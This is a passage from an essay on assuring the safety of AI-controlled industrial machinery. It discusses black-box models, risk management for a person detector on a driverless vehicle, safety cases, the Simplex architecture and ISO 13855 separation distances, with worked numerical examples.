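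London concludes that people should judge a model by carefully measuring its results where causes are poorly understood, and that a general rule in favour of simpler, explainable models would lead to avoidable deaths whenever those models were less accurate. He sets strict conditions. Regulators should restrict each model to the task for which it has been shown to be accurate. Developers should test it on several datasets that reflect the variety of real settings, find out where it becomes inaccurate, and compare it with existing care in trials that measure patient outcomes. Hospitals should keep checking it afterwards.

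One of his examples shows why the restriction to a task matters. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low-risk. They did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The prediction was correct for patients who got that care, but using it to decide who needed intensive care would have endangered patients with asthma. The same mistake is possible in a factory. If a supervisor walked beside a driverless vehicle during its trial, a good record from that trial is poor evidence that the vehicle can run safely without a supervisor.

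Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the argument a philosophical basis in reliabilism, the theory that people are justified in believing something if the belief comes from a process that usually gets things right, even if they cannot explain the process. They look for four kinds of evidence that a computer program is reliable. Developers can compare its output with known solutions and measurements, check whether a result depends on the peculiarities of one model, review the record of earlier successes and failures, and ask experts for their judgement.

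Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations help less than they seem to. Suppose a second program produces a heat map of the pixels that led a model to report a person. The engineer needs a reason to believe the heat map is right, and the program that drew it may be just as hard to understand as the model. This is a good argument against explanations added afterwards, but a weaker one against models simple enough to read directly, which the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin wants for high-stakes decisions. Durán and Jongsma are also not quite consistent. They first say that reliability does not require transparency, but later call transparency necessary, though insufficient, for establishing reliability.

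They do not claim that a reliable result settles what to do. Two doctors may both accept a reliable program's prediction that a premature baby will develop sepsis, yet one may give antibiotics at once while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of this argument compelling but still see reasons for fear. The first is that someone can be justified in believing a result without being justified in acting on it.

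### What carries over to machines

London contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where engineers understand the causes well enough to calculate what load a bridge will bear, and he accepts that explanations deserve more weight there. A driverless vehicle involves both situations. Engineers can calculate its braking distance from physics, but they have no comparable theory of what a person looks like in a camera image, so they can only measure how well a model recognises people. London's argument therefore supports judging the recognition by its results, but it gives no reason to choose a black box where a light curtain would be enough.

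Simple devices do some tasks badly. In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, Adler and Klaes (2022), who work at a Fraunhofer institute for software engineering, point out that conventional protective measures usually react the same way in every situation. For example, a mobile robot makes an emergency stop when it might have steered around the person, and a robot arm moves slowly all day because somebody might come near it. They warn that existing standards may keep AI-based safety functions off the market even where those functions would make work safer.

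Controlled trials are much harder to run with machines. In a drug trial, researchers randomly assign patients to get the drug or not, and the outcome is common enough to count. A similar trial of vehicles would have to compare injuries in factories with and without the model. Serious injuries are so rare in any one factory that the trial would need a huge number of vehicles, and it would expose workers to an unproven machine. Developers therefore count how many people the model detects in test images. This count is closer to a blood value than to the patient outcomes London asks for, because whether a missed person gets hurt also depends on the vehicle's speed, the brakes and the person's reactions.

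Drug researchers can also describe the population they tested. London admits that patients in ordinary clinics often differ from those in trials, but human bodies resemble one another far more than factories do. Even in medicine, Durán and Jongsma report that the reliability of Watson for Oncology, a program that recommends cancer treatments, differed between a hospital in New York and one in Copenhagen. A manufacturer that sells a vehicle to several hundred factories has the same problem at each one.

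The biggest difference is probably that a doctor can think about the output before acting on it. Durán and Jongsma rely on this when they insist on keeping people involved in decisions. A vehicle has a fraction of a second to brake, so its designers have to decide in advance how certain the model must be before the vehicle stops and how many misses they can tolerate. They also make these decisions on behalf of workers on foot, who bear the risk of a vehicle that mainly benefits the employer, whereas a patient takes a drug for their own benefit and can usually refuse it. Supporters of this view need a procedure for making such decisions responsibly, and risk management is meant to provide it.

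### The risk-management cycle for a factory vehicle

In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026) at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems work through most of this procedure for a factory. They take their method from ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in cars, because they found no comparable method for machinery. Their system detects people near a fixed robot arm and stops the arm. The made-up example below puts a similar detector on a driverless vehicle that tows parts through a production hall at 2 metres per second and stops when the detector reports a person in its path.

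The designers begin with the operating conditions. They write down the range of lighting, dust and temperature, the layout of the hall, and what people there wear, carry and do. Kurzidem and colleagues record each condition with its limits and assumptions. They assume, for instance, that people walk at up to 1.6 metres per second. Such figures allow the designers of the vehicle to calculate how early the detector must recognise somebody. Suppose the vehicle takes half a second to react and then slows down by 1 metre per second every second, while a person keeps walking towards it:

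- During the reaction time they approach each other by (2 + 1.6) m/s × 0.5 s = 1.8 m.
- Braking takes 2 seconds, in which the vehicle travels 2 m and the person 3.2 m.
- The detector must therefore recognise the person at a distance of at least 7 m.

For someone running at 3 metres per second, the distance would be 10.5 metres. The designers have to decide whether running is foreseeable in this hall, and testing the model alone would not prompt them to consider it.

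Next they list the hazards and trace each one back to the model errors that could cause it.

| Error of the model | What the vehicle does | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Misses a crouching person | Drives on at full speed | Runs the person over |
| Recognises a person late, as they step out from behind a rack | Brakes too late | Hits the person at reduced speed |
| Reports the person as farther away than they are | Delays braking | Hits the person |
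| Reports a person who is not there | Brakes sharply | Load falls; staff lose patience and switch the detector off |

The third step is to set a target for misses. Suppose the risk assessment calls for PL b, the level Kurzidem and colleagues chose for their detector, which allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. If people enter the vehicle's path twice an hour, the detector may miss at most 1 person in 200,000. The designers may not relax this figure on the grounds that most people would jump aside, since the choice of performance level already takes account of whether people can get out of the way. Adler and Klaes put the error rate of models on common classification tasks between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, even after developers have taken many of the usual measures to reduce it. At 1 in 1,000, the detector would still miss 200 times as many people as the target allows. Kurzidem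 and colleagues consider it impossible to derive definite performance requirements for the model at the start, and treat the early ones as provisional.

The designers then have to collect and manage the data. The training images should cover every operating condition on the list, because they are the closest thing to a specification, and the designers need to keep a separate set for testing. Kurzidem and colleagues warn about hidden patterns in the data. If all the good examples come from bright days and all the bad ones from the night, the model learns to go by the light. They also looked for situations in which common detection programs struggle and collected more images of those. The vehicle's designers would also need images taken from the height of its camera, because a person crouching behind a pallet looks different from there than from the ceiling.

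The test results of Kurzidem and colleagues show how difficult the next step is. Their test set had 2,520 images, in which people appeared 7,532 times, and the model missed them 1,897 times, or about one time in four. They had filled the set with hard cases such as people half hidden behind boxes or completely covered by protective clothing, so the rate on an ordinary working day would probably be lower. But it was far above their target, and they looked for a way to reduce it by combining several images. If the model misses a person in one image with a probability of 0.2518, and the errors in successive images are independent, the probability of missing the person in nine images running is

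0.2518⁹ ≈ 0.000004

which is below the PL b limit of 0.00001.

This calculation has two weaknesses. First, it compares a probability per group of nine images with a limit per hour. If people came near the arm ten times an hour, and the model processed one group of nine images each time, there would be about 4 dangerous failures in 100,000 hours, four times the limit.

The other, more serious weakness is that the method works only if the model's errors are independent, meaning that it has no systematic failures. Kurzidem and colleagues state this condition themselves, but their examples suggest that the model does have some. They show one person bending down to tie a shoe and another carrying a box that hides most of their body. A model that misses the bent figure in one image will probably miss it in the next, which looks almost the same. If only one person in a hundred is in a posture that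 the model never recognises, the miss rate cannot fall below one in a hundred however many images the designers combine, and that is a thousand times the rate Kurzidem and colleagues were aiming for.

On a vehicle, combining images would also take time and cause more false alarms. At ten images per second, the ninth arrives 0.8 seconds after the first, when the vehicle and the walker are 2.9 metres closer together. The camera would therefore have to detect the person at almost 10 metres instead of 7. If a detection in any one of the nine images stops the vehicle, a single false alarm will also stop it. With a false alarm in one image out of 10,000, the vehicle would stop unnecessarily about every 17 minutes.

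After testing, the designers judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they can go back to any earlier step, and changing the machine may work better than changing the model. For example, at 1 metre per second, the vehicle would need to recognise a walking person at only 3.4 metres, and a collision would do less damage. Kurzidem and colleagues sorted the misses they found into hidden people, unusual postures and unexpected clothing. They used several ceiling cameras with different views to address hidden people, and a conventional program that detects motion in the image to address unusual postures. Neither remedy transfers easily to a vehicle, because its cameras move with it and the whole image shifts whenever it drives.

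Finally, the manufacturer monitors the vehicle in use and repeats the cycle when something changes or goes wrong. Kurzidem and colleagues leave the details of this important step out of their study. A detector cannot log the people it missed, so the manufacturer needs another source of information about them, such as a pressure-sensitive bumper, a second sensor or staff reports of near misses.

### The dispute over what "risk" means

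The standards define "risk" in different ways, and the cycle can justify different decisions depending on which definition the designers use. ISO 31000, a general standard for managing risk in organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. That effect can be good or bad, as when a company launches a new product. ISO 12100 defines risk only in terms of harm.

In KAN's *Standardization of AI* (2025), German employers, employees, federal and state governments and accident insurers jointly call on standards committees to use "risk" in the ISO 12100 sense for AI, and expressly reject the ISO 31000 sense. They argue that an organisation may take a risk to gain something, whereas a risk to somebody's safety is always negative for that person and affects the organisation only indirectly.

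Suppose the factory wants to raise the vehicle's speed from 2 to 2.5 metres per second. A manager using ISO 31000 could weigh the additional deliveries against possible compensation and downtime, and find the risk worth taking. ISO 12100 excludes the deliveries from the risk estimate because they do not make a collision less likely or less severe. In product safety, cost can only limit what the designer has to do, and nobody may set profits against injuries. KAN is right to insist on this, particularly for a black box, because a vague estimate of the miss rate makes it easier to justify the answer someone wants.

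Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), engineers in the energy industry, have a different complaint. In *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, which is about oil and gas production at the Norwegian company Equinor, they argue that the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, ties risk to threats to social and human values. They say this does not match the idea of risk in plants where people can die in a fire or explosion. KAN sees less of a conflict and wants the risk management required by the Act to follow the product-safety method.

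Ringstad and colleagues also object that many people assess the risk of AI by testing a model's predictions in laboratory-like conditions, away from where it will work. They add that other frameworks are so comprehensive that companies can hardly follow them. Both criticisms apply to machinery. In the example, the required distance of 7 metres depends on the brakes and on how people walk, and the permitted miss rate depends on how often they cross the vehicle's path. The designers can get these figures only from the vehicle and the hall.

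KAN thinks a safety function needs more than careful development, so a black box that is merely well tested would not be enough. Measures to avoid errors produce the best possible model, but KAN also wants measures to control the errors that remain. The manufacturer must show that a wrong decision by the AI cannot make the machine as a whole behave unsafely, and the machine must go to a safe state if the risk becomes too high.

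### Safety cases

The risk-management cycle produces many documents, and someone still has to show that together they justify using the machine. Engineers do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case is a type of assurance case. KAN's *Safety in AI systems* says such cases are generally considered suitable for technologies that engineers do not yet have enough experience with in safety-critical use.

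Ordinary standards also contain an argument, but it is unstated. Designers who follow ISO 13849-1 assume that its measures will make a control system safe. Adler and Klaes point out that this belief depends on assumptions the committees made when they wrote the standards, for instance that safety functions are fairly simple. If an assumption no longer holds, a designer can comply with every clause without having shown that the product is safe. A safety case sets out the reasoning for one particular product, so that an assessor can challenge it.

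The reasoning starts from a main claim and divides it into sub-claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence. Every step also has to state its assumptions. A much shortened safety case for the vehicle might look like this:

- Main claim: the vehicle is acceptably safe for people on foot in this hall at up to 2 metres per second.
  - Sub-claim A: the vehicle stops in time for anyone whom the detector reports at 7 metres or more. The evidence is the calculation above and brake tests with the heaviest load. It assumes a dry floor and people who walk no faster than 1.6 metres per second.
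  - Sub-claim B: the detector reports people at that distance and misses at most 1 in 200,000. The evidence is a series of tests with people in the hall. It assumes that the tests included the clothing, postures and lighting that occur there.
  - Sub-claim C: people enter the vehicle's path at most twice an hour. The evidence is a count over several weeks. It assumes that the layout and the shifts stay the same.

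Together the sub-claims give at most one dangerous detection failure in 100,000 hours, the limit for PL b. An assessor would accept A and C fairly readily, or ask for another count. The safety case does not make the model safer, but it lets the assessor see that B is the weak point. By the rule used for the saw, the manufacturer would need about 600,000 independent encounters without a miss to support B with 95 percent confidence, and the evidence would still depend on the assumption about clothing, postures and lighting.

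Assumptions can also become rules for the workplace. Adler and Klaes give the example of an infrared camera that detects workers by their body heat. It works only if enough heat gets through their clothes, so the supplier may have to restrict what people wear near the machine. The supplier states this condition in its safety case, and the manufacturer must either meet it or pass it on to the company that uses the machine. This is useful because the safety argument needs both the supplier's knowledge of the camera and the user's knowledge of the clothes. However, the safety case may not cover a worker in a thick winter jacket, and the worker may not know this.

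The best-known template for safety arguments about trained models is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which researchers at the University of York developed. It combines a development process with ready-made patterns for the safety case. Developers first define what the model contributes to the safety of the whole system and derive safety requirements for the model. They then argue in turn that the data, training, testing and installation in the machine are good enough to meet those requirements.

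Klaes and other colleagues criticised this approach in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (Wolny, Vock and colleagues, 2025). They found a difficulty with the word "sufficient". The argument divides a claim that a system is sufficiently safe, over many steps, into smaller claims, such as that the training data are of sufficient quality and that the trained model is sufficiently correct. But these claims depend on each other. Whether 500 images of crouching people are enough depends on how well the model has to recognise them and how well it did after training on them. An assessor therefore cannot approve the data before considering the model, although the purpose of dividing the claim is to let each part be checked separately.

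Klaes and colleagues propose starting with two separate claims. The first is that the error rate stays below a numerical limit, with a stated level of confidence. The second is that the developers have reduced the risk at every stage as far as is reasonably practicable. The second claim alone would not be enough, because the best available model may still be too dangerous for the job. The numerical limit is a real improvement because it comes from outside the model and gives "sufficient" a definite meaning. But developers still have to show that they have met it, which is the hardest part when the limit is as strict as 1 in 200,000.

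### The evidence for safety cases in machinery

Wolny and colleagues, including Adler, work at Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (BAuA), the Federal Network Agency, and Adler and Klaes's Fraunhofer institute. Their literature review gave them the impression that safety researchers agree that safety cases are the best current method for AI and autonomous systems. Car standards already recommend safety cases, but in machinery they are the exception, and neither ISO 13849 nor IEC 61508 provides for them. Wolny and colleagues found examples for pedestrian detection in automated driving but no detailed safety case for AI in machinery, even though the ExamAI research project, which produced Adler and Klaes's paper, had recommended safety cases.

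They also acknowledge, citing earlier work, that the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases is weak. They answer that the same is true of many methods in software and dependability engineering, because meaningful experiments would be laborious and expensive. This explains the lack of evidence, but it gives no reason to expect that machines with a safety case injure fewer people. It is also awkward for people who want to judge models by demonstrated performance, because they would be using a method whose own performance nobody has demonstrated. A more modest defence, which doesn't depend on a controlled experiment, is that a written argument lets outsiders find gaps, as in the vehicle example.

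Even a carefully written case may not be accepted. Wolny and colleagues note that following the available guidance can hardly guarantee that an argument will be strong enough or satisfy a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products before they enter the EU market. Researchers have not agreed on how to structure such arguments, and often do not know how frequently dangerous situations will arise in use. Wolny and colleagues propose publicly developing one example from autonomous machinery, so that companies and researchers could raise objections, collect the replies and compare versions of the argument.

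Some of the missing material has since appeared. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026) offers reusable templates for AI systems in general. The person detector of Kurzidem and colleagues is much closer to what is needed for machinery, because it comes with operating conditions, a numerical target, test results and an account of what went wrong. However, the detector had still not met its target at the end of this first round of development, so the work provides material for a safety case but not a complete one.

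Wolny and colleagues suggest introducing machines gradually to collect evidence that nobody can gather beforehand. A manufacturer would start with a few machines and a human supervisor, as operators of driverless taxis have done, and check the assumptions of the safety case against data from use. If the assumptions hold, it could sell more machines with less supervision. This is probably the most realistic way to find out how often people cross a vehicle's path or crouch in front of it. But the supervisor would have to be able to stop the vehicle in time, and people may behave differently because the supervisor is there. The manufacturer would also have to decide beforehand which results would stop the expansion, since otherwise it could easily mistake months without an accident for proof of safety.

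## The view that a conventional safeguard should carry the safety claim

The weak point in the safety case for the driverless vehicle was the person detector, because its miss rate is hard to prove. A designer can avoid this problem by not relying on the detector for safety. The trained model still steers the vehicle, but a safety laser scanner at the front applies the brakes whenever something enters a zone ahead. The scanner detects objects by timing reflected pulses of light. It cannot tell a person from a pallet, but it doesn't need to, because the vehicle brakes for both. The safety claim then depends on the scanner, the brakes and the size of the zone, all of which engineers can test by the usual methods.

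People who take this view accept that nobody can prove what the model will do. They want a machine that hurts nobody even if the model gives the worst possible command. The model then needs no rigorous safety proof. The same is true of the AI assistance systems that Beckers recommended in DGUV Forum, but those systems support an operator instead of running the machine.

### How the Simplex architecture works

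This arrangement is a form of runtime assurance, in which a simple component that engineers can verify supervises a complex one that they cannot. The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered it for control systems and described it in 2001 as the Simplex architecture. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, a paper Sha co-wrote, explain the basic design before extending it. On the vehicle it would work like this:

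1. The high-performance controller, here the trained model, proposes an action, such as driving on at 2 metres per second.
2. A monitor checks the proposal against limits that engineers have calculated beforehand.
3. A switching rule settles what happens next. If the proposal passes the check, the vehicle carries it out. If it fails, a fallback controller takes over.
4. The fallback controller brings the machine to a safe state. It can do far less than the model, but it is simple enough to verify. On the vehicle it only has to brake.
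5. The vehicle stands still, which is its safe state, until the way ahead is clear.

With a scanner, the check is even simpler. The monitor does not use the model's proposals. It is designed on the assumption that the vehicle will keep going, so it brakes as soon as anything enters the zone.

The design works only if the monitor switches to the fallback controller while that controller can still reach the safe state. From 2 metres per second, the vehicle in the example needs 3 metres to stop, including the distance it covers while reacting. If a pallet stands in its path and the fallback takes over 3 metres away, the vehicle stops just in time. If the fallback takes over at 2.9 metres, the vehicle hits the pallet at about 0.45 metres per second, even though the monitor, the fallback controller and the brakes have all worked. The monitor also needs a margin for the time between its checks.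 If it checks ten times a second, the vehicle travels 0.2 metres between checks, so the switching limit has to be 3.2 metres.

Bansal and colleagues put this condition in mathematical form. They define a set of states in which the fallback controller always has a safe action that keeps the machine in the set. If the machine starts in this set and the monitor never approves an unsafe action, then every action the machine carries out is safe, because either the monitor approved it or the fallback controller chose it. The proof does not depend on the model, so it holds however large or opaque the model is.

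However, the proof covers only one step at a time. An action can be harmless in itself and still take the machine out of the set, as when the vehicle drives past the 3-metre mark without touching anything. The monitor's limits must therefore also rule out actions after which the fallback would come too late. Finding these limits is most of the engineering work and requires knowing how the machine brakes, tips and slides.

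### How far away the safeguard has to be

For safeguards that detect people, the international standard ISO 13855 expresses the switching condition as a distance. Suppose a trained model controls an unfenced robot arm that sorts metal castings, and a safety laser scanner monitors the floor around it. The scanner must detect anyone walking towards the arm while they are still far enough away for the arm to stop before they reach it.

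The current version is the third edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), which replaced the edition of 2010. It came out on 21 November 2024, according to SICK's *From theory to safe implementation* (2025), an interview with the scanner manufacturer's standards expert. DGUV gives October 2025 as the date of the current German version. The general formula, as explained in Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, is

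S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

S is the separation distance and K is the person's approach speed, normally 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2 metres per second for a reaching hand. T is the overall response time, which includes the time the sensor and control system take to react, the time the machine takes to stop, and a tolerance. Designers who measure it on the machine must use the longest of ten measurements.

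The other two terms are supplements. D_DS is how far part of the body can get past the safeguard before triggering it. For example, somebody can lean over the top of an upright detection zone, and the trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation gives 1.2 metres as the largest supplement for this. Z allows for factors such as a scanner's measurement error or the wear of a vehicle's brakes.

If the arm stops half a second after someone enters the zone, the distance before the supplements is

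1.6 m/s × 0.5 s = 0.8 m

A longer stopping time makes the zone larger, and a larger zone can reduce the robot's output. The table shows this for a made-up workshop where the arm reaches 1.5 metres from its base and the supplements add up to 1.2 metres. Twenty people an hour walk past on a straight path 4 metres from the base, and the robot resumes work 10 seconds after each person leaves the zone.

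| Overall response time | Distance before supplements | Radius of the zone around the base | Working time lost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.8 m | 3.5 m | None |
| 1.0 s | 1.6 m | 4.3 m | 4.0 min |
| 1.5 s | 2.4 m | 5.1 m | 4.7 min |
| 2.0 s | 3.2 m | 5.9 m | 5.1 min |

Most of the lost output comes when the zone first reaches the path. As the zone grows further, each person spends only a little longer in it. Moving the path 2 metres further out would avoid the loss in every row, so the workshop's layout can matter more to output than the model's quality. The zone also takes up floor space, about 38 square metres in the first row and 109 in the last.

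The model can affect this calculation through T. An arm that swings a heavy casting quickly takes longer to stop than one that moves a light casting slowly, and a trained controller may choose movements that nobody tried when measuring the stopping time. The designer has to measure T at the highest speed and heaviest load the model could command, or prevent such movements with a conventional speed limit. The arm's reach also needs a limit, such as a mechanical stop, because the distance is measured from the edge of the danger zone, which depends on how far the arm can reach.

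A moving machine needs a longer distance because it also approaches the person. Pilz's version of the formula for this case adds a term for how far the hazard moves. For the driverless vehicle, it gives 7 metres before supplements, the same distance at which the person detector had to recognise somebody. Replacing the detector with a scanner makes the safety claim much easier to prove but does not shorten the distance.

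The 7 metres are enough only if the vehicle does not speed up before it brakes. If the model accelerated the vehicle by 1 metre per second every second during the reaction time, the vehicle would be moving at 2.5 metres per second when it began to brake. It would need 4.25 metres to stop, and the person could walk 4.8 metres before it did, so the required distance would grow to about 9 metres. A conventional limit that holds the vehicle to 2 metres per second removes the need for the extra 2 metres.

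The standard applies to people aged 14 and over and does not consider running, jumping or falling. A person running at 3 metres per second covers 1.5 metres while the robot arm is stopping, nearly twice the 0.8 metres calculated for walking. According to DGUV, the standard mentions systems that monitor a three-dimensional space but does not specify how to position their detection zones. If the calculated distance does not fit into the workshop, ISO requires the designer to change the safeguard or the machine and repeat the procedure. Training the model better would not reduce the distance, because the formula has no term for the model's performance.

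### Ways to avoid needless stops

A scanner with a large zone stops the machine for many people who were never in danger. Slowing down first can avoid some of these stops. ISO calls this speed and separation control, a safety function that adapts the machine's speed or path to a person's measured position. At 1 metre per second, the vehicle in the example needs a distance of only 3.4 metres. If somebody appears further ahead, it can slow to that speed and keep going, stopping only if they come within 3.4 metres. The speed reduction must be as reliable as the stop, because the shorter distance is safe only if the vehicle has slowed down.

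Another remedy is to give the monitor better information, which the trained model can often provide. Designers have traditionally refused to use the model's information because an error in the model could then cause an error in the monitor as well. Bansal and colleagues examine when designers can use it after all. Their work is about automated cars, but much the same problem arises with driverless vehicles in factories.

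They start from an earlier system, Perception Simplex, in which a trained model drives the car while a conventional program looks for obstacles in laser scanner data. The program is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the scanner and the program. With made-up values of 0.05 for k and 0.2 metres for b, an obstacle 10 metres away must be at least 0.7 metres high, and one 20 metres away at least 1.2 metres. The program is therefore certain to detect low obstacles only at close range, which limits how fast the car can go and still be certain to stop. If the model misses an obstacle that the program detects, the car comes to a full stop. The program has no information about where the lanes are, so the car also stops for some obstacles beside its lane.

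Synergistic Simplex adds two-way communication between the model and the monitor. When the model's plan is unsafe, the monitor sends it the obstacle's location and requests a new plan. The car follows the new plan only if it passes the check, and otherwise brakes. The monitor also uses the lane markings detected by the model to choose its response to an obstacle. It brakes for one in the car's own lane, eases off the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores anything further away.

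Bansal and colleagues allow the monitor to use a function of the model only if it is independent of the function being monitored, meaning that neither feeds into the other. A monitor for obstacle detection can use lane detection, because the model does not use lanes to detect obstacles or obstacles to detect lanes. It cannot use a program that prepares sensor data for the obstacle detector, because an error there could make the model overlook an obstacle and mislead the monitor at the same time. Bansal and colleagues also exclude functions that use the detector's results, because these would create a loop that their analysis does not cover.

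They tested the design in a driving simulator by making the model behave as if an obstacle were not there, and did ten runs for each combination of system and obstacle position.

| System | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle beside the lane: runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, using lane detection | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

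When the obstacle was beside the lane, none of the systems caused a collision, so nearly all the stops under Perception Simplex were needless. When it was in the lane, both protected cars braked to a standstill, which ended the run before they completed their routes. In a separate simulator, Bansal and colleagues tested the other direction of communication, in which the monitor sends information about the obstacle to the planning program. The car completed 29 of 39 runs. They have not yet tested both directions in one system.

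The runs show how much output a monitor can regain by knowing where the lanes are, but they are weak evidence of safety in a factory. Every obstacle stood still, every sensor worked, and the researchers assumed that lane detection was always correct. People in a production hall walk around, which is why ISO 13855 includes an approach speed.

The assumption about lane detection deserves the most scrutiny. Bansal and colleagues compare it to the assumption in every Simplex design that the brakes will work, and argue that a car with faulty lane detection is dangerous anyway. But engineers can test brakes and estimate how often they fail, whereas lane detection is the kind of trained function that Simplex was meant to make harmless. If lane and obstacle detection fail together, and each error has an even chance of passing along each link to the next function, their formulas give a 75 percent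 probability that the car's plan is faulty for the model alone, 50 percent with Perception Simplex and 62.5 percent with Synergistic Simplex. The independence condition does not prevent such double failures, since both functions use the same camera and laser data, and glare could upset both.

The comparison with brakes would be harder to defend in many factories. Suppose the scanner's monitor let the vehicle pass a group of workers at full speed because the model had detected a railing between the vehicle and the workers. The vehicle could drive safely without recognising railings, so by using that detection the designer would make people's safety depend on it for the first time.

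### A second controller before the shutdown

On some machines, a conventional controller can keep the machine running when the model fails. Heydari Shahna and Mattila (2025), in *Synthesis of Deep Neural Networks with Safe Robust Adaptive Control*, built such a system for a wheeled machine of about 6,000 kilograms. Its electric motors drive hydraulic pumps, which power the wheels. The relationship between motor speed and wheel speed is complicated, especially on rough ground, and a neural network learned it from recordings. The researchers made the recordings in a safe environment, gradually raising the commands to their maximum under human supervision.

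The network provides precise control in conditions like those in the recordings, but it may fail on ground it has not encountered. Two safety layers therefore compare the actual wheel speed with the intended one. If the difference exceeds a first limit, the inner layer switches the network off and activates a conventional adaptive controller, which responds less well but copes better with disturbances. This controller remains in use for the rest of the operation. If the difference then exceeds an outer limit, the outer layer shuts the machine down.

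Heydari Shahna (2025), in *Robust Deep Learning Control with Guaranteed Performance for Safe and Reliable Robotization*, the doctoral thesis that includes this work, explains how such a limit can tighten over time:

limit at time t = (initial limit − final limit) × e^(−ct) + final limit

The constant c sets how quickly the limit tightens. With made-up values of 0.5 metres per second for the initial limit, 0.1 for the final limit and 1 per second for c, the machine may deviate by up to 0.5 metres per second at the start, 0.25 after one second and 0.12 after three. Larger deviations are therefore allowed only briefly. The monitoring function contains a logarithm that becomes undefined when the deviation reaches the limit, and the control system can use this to trigger the shutdown.

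Heydari Shahna added the inner layer because a shutdown limit on its own stops the machine whether or not the deviation is dangerous. He and Mattila tested the network in normal conditions, the adaptive controller under disturbances, and then both together under disturbances, on routes that included a circle and an S-shaped curve. The thesis reports that the combination improved the machine's availability. Heydari Shahna and Mattila also prove that the whole system is stable, meaning roughly that deviations die away quickly, provided the disturbances have an upper bound.

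This is a real machine rather than a simulation, and the design addresses a real hazard, since a six-tonne machine out of control can crush people. But both layers monitor only the wheels. If the planned route leads towards a worker, a machine that follows it perfectly will pass both checks and run the worker over. Heydari Shahna and Mattila claim only that the design adheres to safety standards "to some extent". A site using this machine would still need a scanner, a fence or another way to keep people out of its path.

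### Measuring the trade between protection and output

Fraunhofer IKS, the institute where Kurzidem and colleagues built their person detector, measured both protection and output in a project for the Japanese company Hitachi. The institute's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes a simulated robot arm that had to move a workpiece to a target without hitting a worker who entered the workspace in various ways. The arm's controller had learned its movements by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards for good results.

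The researchers listed risks to such a controller and chose measures against them, grouping the measures into self-protection, self-monitoring and self-checking. They call the measures around the controller, taken together, the AI Safety Envelope. They ran 10,000 simulated scenarios and counted how many the arm completed safely and how many successfully. Each measure increased the share of safe runs, and all of them together increased it further. The envelope also intervened in some runs that the controller would have completed safely on its own. Fraunhofer IKS considers the resulting loss of productivity acceptable but gives no figures for the rate of safe or successful runs.

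Without these figures, nobody else can judge the trade-off. An envelope that raised the share of safe runs from 90 to 99 percent would be a great improvement but still unfit to protect people by itself. The result also supports a weaker claim than the one made for a safety laser scanner, where the claim is that the arm will stop before anybody reaches it, whatever the controller does. A higher share of safe runs is statistical evidence about one controller in one set of scenarios, and the share might change after retraining. The envelope could still reduce how often a conventional safeguard has to stop the arm.

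### Machines that cannot simply stop

Simplex needs a safe state, and for some machines standstill is not safe. The survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which covers robots and other machines that use AI to act physically, gives the examples of robots that are balancing, carrying a person, or holding something hot or fragile. A two-legged robot that loses power in mid-step will fall, possibly onto the person it was supposed to avoid. Such a machine may have to retreat, put down its load or take a stable posture before it stops. Stopping can also be unsafe for ordinary machines on slopes. Heydari Shahna drove a 6,650-kilogram boom lift over an icy, rocky incline where it risked skidding or tipping. On such ground, a machine may slide even with its wheels locked.

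The fallback controller then has to do much more than brake. To lower a load safely, it needs data on the load's weight and on whether the space below is clear. To keep a robot upright, it needs working sensors, power and a lot of computation. Each addition makes the controller harder to verify, while the argument for Simplex depends on the fallback being simple. These manoeuvres also take time, so the monitor has to intervene earlier and will interrupt the model more often. The survey recommends keeping the functions needed for balance, braking and supporting loads on the machine, so that they still work if the connection to a remote computer fails. It also recommends preventing the model from directly overriding collision and force protection.

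Even where standstill is safe, a safeguard protects people only from the hazards its designers anticipated. ISO 13855 does not apply to objects thrown by a machine. If the model chooses a poor grip and the arm flings a casting across the workshop, it can hit someone well outside the scanner's zone. The claim that people are safe whatever the model does is therefore true only if the designer has considered everything the model could make the machine do, including dropping and throwing things. Here, the designer might still have to add a fence, or limit the arm's speed so that any casting it drops lands close by.

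### What the model contributes

If a conventional safeguard is enough to protect people, the model adds productivity but no safety. The safeguard may also reduce that productivity gain. An employer who buys a robot that can work around people, and then surrounds it with a zone in which it must stop, has paid for an ability the robot can hardly use. Adler and Klaes similarly complained about protective measures that react the same way to every situation.

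Supporters reply that this division of labour is intended. The model handles tasks that conventional programs do badly, such as picking up jumbled castings, while the scanner detects people, which nobody can show that the model does reliably. The manufacturer can also retrain or replace the model without proving again that the arm stops in time, as long as the limits on speed, load and reach stay the same. If a trained person detector were the safety function, the manufacturer would have to check what each new version misses.

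The model can also make the safeguard less of a nuisance. If the model detects people early and steers the vehicle around them, the scanner intervenes less often and staff have less reason to disable it. When the model misses someone, the scanner intervenes, causing an unnecessary delay instead of an injury.

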